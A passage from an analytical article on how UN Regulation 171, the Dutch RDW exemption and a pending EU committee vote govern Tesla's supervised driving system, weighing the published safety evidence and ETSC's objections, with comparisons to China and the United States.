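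According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, the change allows a car to overtake, for example, without asking the driver to confirm. On motorways, it may do so while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but on other roads, including city streets, the hands must stay on. The amendments also tighten driver monitoring and warnings.

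The session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) show that some governments were uneasy. Norway welcomed the stricter monitoring but stated a reservation, because more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres begun by the system might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments did not answer that question, but explained that each new version added uses for the technology and was not meant to correct safety problems in the last one. The chair of the working party said the group would welcome safety data from any delegation.

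In May the working party discussed the concept of "highway-like roads". GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a proposal to allow hands-off driving on such roads at up to 130 km/h. China objected that the concept did not fit its classification of roads, and Norway asked what the safety benefit would be, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. The working party sent an amended proposal to a vote in November. The task force has paused until governments and companies bring it new proposals and report their experience with the existing rules.

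### The Dutch exemption

FSD did not comply with even the coming version of the regulation, because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and begins manoeuvres itself, in cities as well as on motorways. Tesla therefore needed an exemption. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law allows a national authority to approve technology that is incompatible with the common rules. On April 10, 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD under this article, at first for the Netherlands only. Ford had used the same article for BlueCruise on motorways.

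ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* describes how the exemption can spread. Other member states may recognise it for their own roads. To extend it to the whole EU, the European Commission has to put it to a vote in a committee of national representatives, which meets in private. If the committee agrees, Article 40 obliges the Commission to bring Regulation 171 into line with the exemption. ETSC's strongest procedural objection is that one country's exemption could thus change the general rule.

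RDW said in its first statement that an FSD driver remains responsible and must always be in control. The car checks that the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are available to take the wheel. If the driver repeatedly fails to pay attention, the car temporarily locks the system.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed questions in the Dutch parliament on June 16, describes an assessment that lasted more than 18 months. RDW carried out over 1,000 test runs and tested for more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe, and compared test cars using FSD with recent Teslas without it. RDW's own data experts checked Tesla's statistics.

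The test programme is substantial, but outsiders can't judge whether it supports RDW's conclusion without seeing the results. RDW says it cannot always disclose information because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive material. Secrecy is a particular problem for the comparison because its result depends on who was driving. People who know they are in a test car probably supervise it better than owners do in everyday driving.

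### From "safer than" to "at least as safe as"

In its first statement, RDW said that strict driver monitoring made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". After the debate in June, it said that FSD was "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems", and gave no reason for the change. The second claim is much weaker, because it would be true even if FSD were no safer than the other systems. Neither statement compares FSD with a person driving by hand in a car with modern emergency braking. RDW also says that driver assistance, used correctly, makes "a positive contribution to road safety", but whether drivers use it correctly is in dispute.

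By then nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. The Netherlands has roughly one road death for every 200 million kilometres driven, so ordinary driving over that distance would lead to only about 0.1 deaths on average. The absence of a death is therefore almost no evidence of the system's safety. Less serious crashes are more common and could be informative, but RDW did not define a "relevant" incident.

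Tesla claims that collisions are up to seven times less likely per kilometre with FSD engaged, Auto Express reports. The comparison can mislead if drivers use FSD mostly on easier roads, or if the cars in the comparison group are older. Crashes that an attentive driver prevented also count in the software's favour. According to ETSC (2026), Reuters reported on June 15 that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. RDW says in its explanation that it had validated how Tesla collected its data and did not rely on the manufacturer alone.

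### ETSC's objections and the replies

On April 16, the group sent RDW nine questions, which ETSC published as *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It asked for the evidence of a safety benefit beyond that of the emergency braking and lane-keeping systems European law already requires. It also asked how the car detects that hands are "available", and whether it detects a phone in them. Other questions concerned driving at night, testing in other countries, and overreliance after weeks or months of use.

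RDW has not published a point-by-point answer, but its statements address some of the objections:

| ETSC's objection | Reply from RDW or Tesla |
|---|---|
| There is no public evidence that FSD makes driving safer | RDW tested the system itself and checked Tesla's data, and Tesla claims far fewer collisions |
| Drivers stop paying attention, and a camera can't tell whether their minds are on the road | RDW relies on continuous, strict monitoring of the driver |
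| US regulators are investigating FSD over red lights and poor visibility | RDW says the American and European versions are not comparable |
| No European body investigates such crashes independently | RDW gets reports from Tesla every month instead of every year |

The reply that the European and American versions differ is fair, because different software may not share a fault. But it doesn't show that RDW tested for the faults under investigation in America, and it also makes American safety statistics weaker evidence about the European version. Drivers in the Netherlands have filmed FSD crossing solid lane lines. The videos don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that the European software also has trouble with traffic rules.

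The reply about attention is the weakest, because the regulation's drafters accept that monitoring cannot detect a wandering mind. RDW may have evidence that Tesla's monitoring does better, and that evidence would be the most useful part of the file to publish. ETSC's demand for proof from months of ordinary use is harder to meet in advance, because only drivers who already have the system can provide that data. A limited approval with monthly reports is one way to collect it, but the approval becomes less limited each time another country recognises it before the results are public.

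Monthly reports also do not replace independent investigations like those of the NTSB. According to ETSC, when a Swiss representative asked who would analyse data from other countries, RDW answered that it would contact the authorities there if a situation arose.

### Twelve countries and a vote

ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) reports that Lithuania was the first to recognise the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia. Belgium and Denmark joined them on June 10, although a Danish motoring association said it had found a serious error in the system's behaviour. Italy's endorsement in November brought the total to 12 of the 27 member states, according to Prior's *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (2026).

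Larger countries were more doubtful. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France at first said it would oppose the system because of concerns about speed and driver monitoring. Under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla made three changes:

- It tightened the monitoring of drivers.
- It cut the amount by which drivers can set the car to exceed the speed limit from 50 percent to 10 percent.
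- It renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

The old speed setting would have let a car drive at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, and the new one allows 55. Even 55 is hard to reconcile with Regulation 171, whose 2024 text bans any setting that adds a standing margin to the speed limit. The new name is clearly better than "Full Self-Driving", because Regulation 171 forbids manufacturers to mislead customers about a system's level of automation, and RDW had to describe this system as "not self-driving".

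The committee had discussed the Dutch request at two earlier meetings without voting. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the draft agenda for the December 15 meeting is the first to mention a possible vote, and that the meeting had already moved from December 1 to December 7 and then to December 15. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi) reports that the Commission has confirmed Tesla must make further safety changes before it can get EU-wide approval.

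Approval requires the votes of at least 15 member states with 65 percent of the EU's population. On December 4 the French transport minister announced that France would vote in favour. If the 12 countries that have accepted the system nationally also vote in favour, Tesla needs two more countries. The population threshold may be harder to reach, because most of the 12 are small and Germany alone has almost a fifth of the EU's population. A rejection would cancel the national approvals, including the Dutch one.

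### China and the United States

China does not apply the UN regulation and is writing its own standard. In September 2025, six months after the Xiaomi crash in Anhui, its industry ministry published a draft of a mandatory national standard for what it calls combined driver assistance. The draft requires cars to monitor the driver's hands and gaze, and to pass tests on tracks and public roads. The ministry proposed applying it to new models from 2027. China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the standard was still in development.

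China's draft standard, like Regulation 171, requires the car to check the driver's attention. The main difference is that the UN forum has allowed supervised cars to do more with each version of its regulation, while China began its standard when such systems were already common on its roads and sometimes steered cars into barriers. Tesla started sending its software to some cars in China on December 4, and Elon Musk expected approval there within the month.

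In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal standards, none of which covers how a Level 2 system should monitor its driver or hand back control. NHTSA steps in afterwards, by collecting crash reports, investigating and seeking recalls. An American driver may therefore use a system that no authority has tested in advance. In Europe, an authority has tested the system, but there is no equivalent of NHTSA or the NTSB to find out why it failed on the road.
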